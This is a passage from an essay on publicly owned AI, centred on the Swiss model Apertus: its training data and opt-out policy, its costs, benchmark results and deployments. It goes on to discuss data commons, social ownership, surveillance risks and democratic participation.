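*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the Swiss team's technical report, describes training the model mainly on web pages, many of them from Common Crawl's archive. In January 2025 the team checked the largest websites for a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. If a site now blocked AI crawlers, the team removed even copies made years before the block. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If the team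 found no such file, it treated the pages as usable. Schneier and Sanders wrote that the team had trained Apertus entirely on data licensed for AI, but the report supports a weaker claim.

This is still scraping, with a stricter opt-out than usual. If the hiker had described a trail on a public forum, the forum's owner would have decided whether to block crawlers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but that leaves people's names and stories in the text. To keep the model from reproducing its training text, they left about 2% of the word fragments out of the calculation used to train it. In their tests this largely worked, even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

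Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, estimate that the computing for Apertus would cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 others contributed. The estimate excludes their pay, and Switzerland already had the supercomputer.

The first version of Apertus was much weaker than the best commercial models. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored more than 92%. Sanders and Schneier found it closer to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022. In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which reasons better and can also interpret images. Imanol Schlag, one of the team's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

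By September 2026, Apertus had more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). The canton of Ticino chose it to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but had not used it for clients, because its answers were less faithful to their sources than those of commercial models.

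The team is also trying to learn from users without the opt-out defaults of OpenAI and Anthropic. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the researchers will receive feedback that users of Proton's assistant Lumo choose to give.

### A commons for AI

In *Dismantling AI capitalism*, Verdegem (2022) proposes turning the data, computing power and expertise that a few companies now control into a commons, a resource that a community owns and manages together. Governments would pay for supercomputers and for university jobs good enough to keep researchers from leaving. Communities and workers would help decide which work to automate. Verdegem prefers common ownership to breaking up the companies, because a social network is useful mainly when it connects everyone.

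Wikipedia is probably the best working example. Volunteers write it, donations pay for it, and anyone may copy it. AI companies have trained on it, and in 2025 the foundation that runs Wikipedia reported about 8% fewer human page views than a year earlier, partly because people were getting answers from AI. Fewer visitors may mean fewer volunteers and donors. This supports Vincent and colleagues' objection that open data helps whoever has the most money to exploit it. They suggest licences that let everyone except the market leaders use shared data freely.

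A commons also has to keep its funders from taking control. In *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, Garrido Merchán (2026) proposes letting companies and governments pay into shared AI infrastructure without getting more votes or a share of any surplus. This would prevent them from formally buying control, but a dominant supplier could still threaten to leave. Garrido Merchán accepts that dependence on such a supplier may be unavoidable for chips at present. Apertus has this dependence because the Swiss supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips.

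### Full social ownership

Social ownership goes furthest, since the public would own the data centres and models, and elected bodies would decide what to build. *Theory, Reality, and Possibilities for a Digital/Communicative Socialist Society* (Boucas, 2020) draws on André Gorz's later work to suggest what this could achieve. Gorz wanted automation to reduce necessary work and the state to provide shared facilities where people could make things for themselves. He also warned that any large organisation, whether market or state, limits personal freedom, and he wanted to protect family life, friendships and private interests from both. Anyone who accepts that warning has a reason to keep the hiker's conversations out of public ownership, even if the public owns the chatbot.

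No country has built a leading AI system this way. Chile's socialist government tried something related with Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 until a military coup ended it in 1973. Nationalised factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex. Cybersyn tracked factory output rather than people's private lives, so it is weak evidence of how a socialist AI system would treat personal data.

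### Public owners may also spy

The Stasi showed that a state can collect data about people without a profit motive. Garrido Merchán adds that the state that is supposed to enforce privacy also runs the intelligence agencies that breach it. This objection applies most strongly to full social ownership, because the same government could control the chatbot, the chats and the police.

A publicly owned model doesn't have to give the government its users' conversations. Organisations can run Apertus on their own computers, as the Basel news site Bajour does in its newsroom, so neither the Swiss government nor a company needs to receive what its journalists type. But an open model can still be used for surveillance, since a police force could download Apertus and use it to search people's messages.

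Cooperatives and bargaining groups have no police of their own, but a large pool of members' data would attract investigators and thieves. They could reduce this risk by negotiating over data that stays with each member. Signal's approach of not collecting data is safer still, but a group can't train a model on data that nobody shares.

### Lawful data may produce weaker models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the basic version of Apertus, before they trained it to follow instructions, with models of similar size from Meta and Alibaba. These are average scores on two sets of tests:

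| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 70B** | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| **Meta's Llama 3.1 70B** | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| **Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B** | 69.8% | 72.5% |

Apertus performed about as well as Llama on language understanding but worse on factual knowledge. The data rules may explain some of that gap, but the models also differ in their training methods and in how much text they were trained on in each language. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that giving up some data affects performance.

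In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues isolated the effect better by training small models with and without the pages that websites had closed to AI crawlers. General knowledge hardly changed, but medical knowledge got worse when the major publishers' pages were missing. This loss could grow as more websites opt out.

Requiring permission first would remove far more text from training data than honouring opt-outs. The best evidence on how well models can perform without that text is Comma, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models that the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners trained in 2025 on public-domain and openly licensed text. They did about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power. That is encouraging, but those Llama models were two years old by then, and a leading chatbot needs much more text.

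Collective bargaining might avoid the problem by persuading people to contribute data instead of only withholding it. Vincent and colleagues argue that people provide better data when they have a stake in the result. This is plausible for a doctor correcting a model's medical advice, but they offer no experiment to support it.

### The cost of keeping up

Apertus's computing cost at most $100 million. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend 3,200 times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies' data centres also serve customers and run many models, but no public project spends nearly as much. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

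Paying for data would make this harder. Sanders and Schneier criticise the Apertus team for not compensating creators and warn that public developers may fall further behind if they don't buy licensed data. But Anthropic's settlement with authors was 15 times the highest estimate of Apertus's computing costs. It was for piracy, so an ordinary licence would probably be cheaper, but high prices would still favour the companies that can most easily pay them.

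Governments could share the expense, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN, to which more than 20 countries together contribute over a billion Swiss francs a year. They could also decide not to compete for the best general chatbot. Ticino, for example, mainly needed reliable translation. Governments with smaller ambitions may still come to depend on companies. Sanders and Schneier describe how Singapore's public project, SEA-LION, trained its early models from scratch on permissively licensed data but later adapted models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data is secret.

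### Few people take part

Facebook once let its users vote on its data policies. In November 2012 it proposed several changes, including an end to the voting. About 668,000 people voted on them that December, and nearly nine in ten opposed the changes. But the result was binding only if 30% of Facebook's more than a billion users took part. Turnout was less than 0.1%, so the company went ahead. Facebook had in effect counted non-voters as agreeing, so a fairer design would have produced a different result, though probably not a much higher turnout.

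Public ownership doesn't guarantee more participation. The Apertus team wrote a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Among those who gave a definite opinion, 97.3% agreed with the principles on average. Such high agreement is unsurprising, since the principles included preventing harm and communicating respectfully. None of the principles covered what data the team should train on. Anthropic, a private company, had already invited roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose rules for a model and vote on them.

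Sanders and Schneier note that the Swiss researchers deliberately keep their distance from political institutions. That protects the model from a government that wants to control it, but leaves voters with little say. In a commons or a cooperative, by contrast, members could decide everything, but most would be too busy to take part.

Supporters can reply that democracy doesn't need everyone to attend every meeting. Members could elect representatives, as dairy farmers do, or choose a group by lot and pay them to study the question. In unions, participation rises when a decision affects people's income. The hiker probably wouldn't attend a meeting, but might well vote for a representative who promised to keep holiday photographs out of training data.

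### Changing commercial practice or existing beside it

Of these alternatives, collective bargaining most directly changes what companies do, because a contract binds the company that signs it. Studios now need an actor's consent to create a digital replica, and this protection doesn't depend on building a public film studio. But so far, these contracts mainly protect people who already had a union or valuable copyrights.

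Apertus mostly operates alongside the commercial market. Sanders and Schneier knew of no other developer that applied opt-outs so thoroughly to old copies of web pages. Ticino no longer needs to send its documents to a commercial translator, but OpenAI can keep training on the hiker's chats no matter how many people download Apertus. Governments could give Apertus more influence by buying only AI that meets the same data rules.

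Public models could also affect what courts and regulators accept. When the court in Cologne let Meta train on public posts, it provisionally agreed that no milder method would work as well. A strong model trained only on licensed text would make that harder to argue. Comma is a better example than Apertus, because Apertus also relies on people opting out, but neither is good enough yet to settle whether a milder method would work as well.

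Public alternatives can also come under commercial pressure. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that lets anyone try the public model Apertus online, depends partly on computing donated by Amazon and other companies. It has said it will consider advertising to cover its costs. If it chose ads based on what people typed, someone who asked Apertus about hiking trails could still see an ad for boots.
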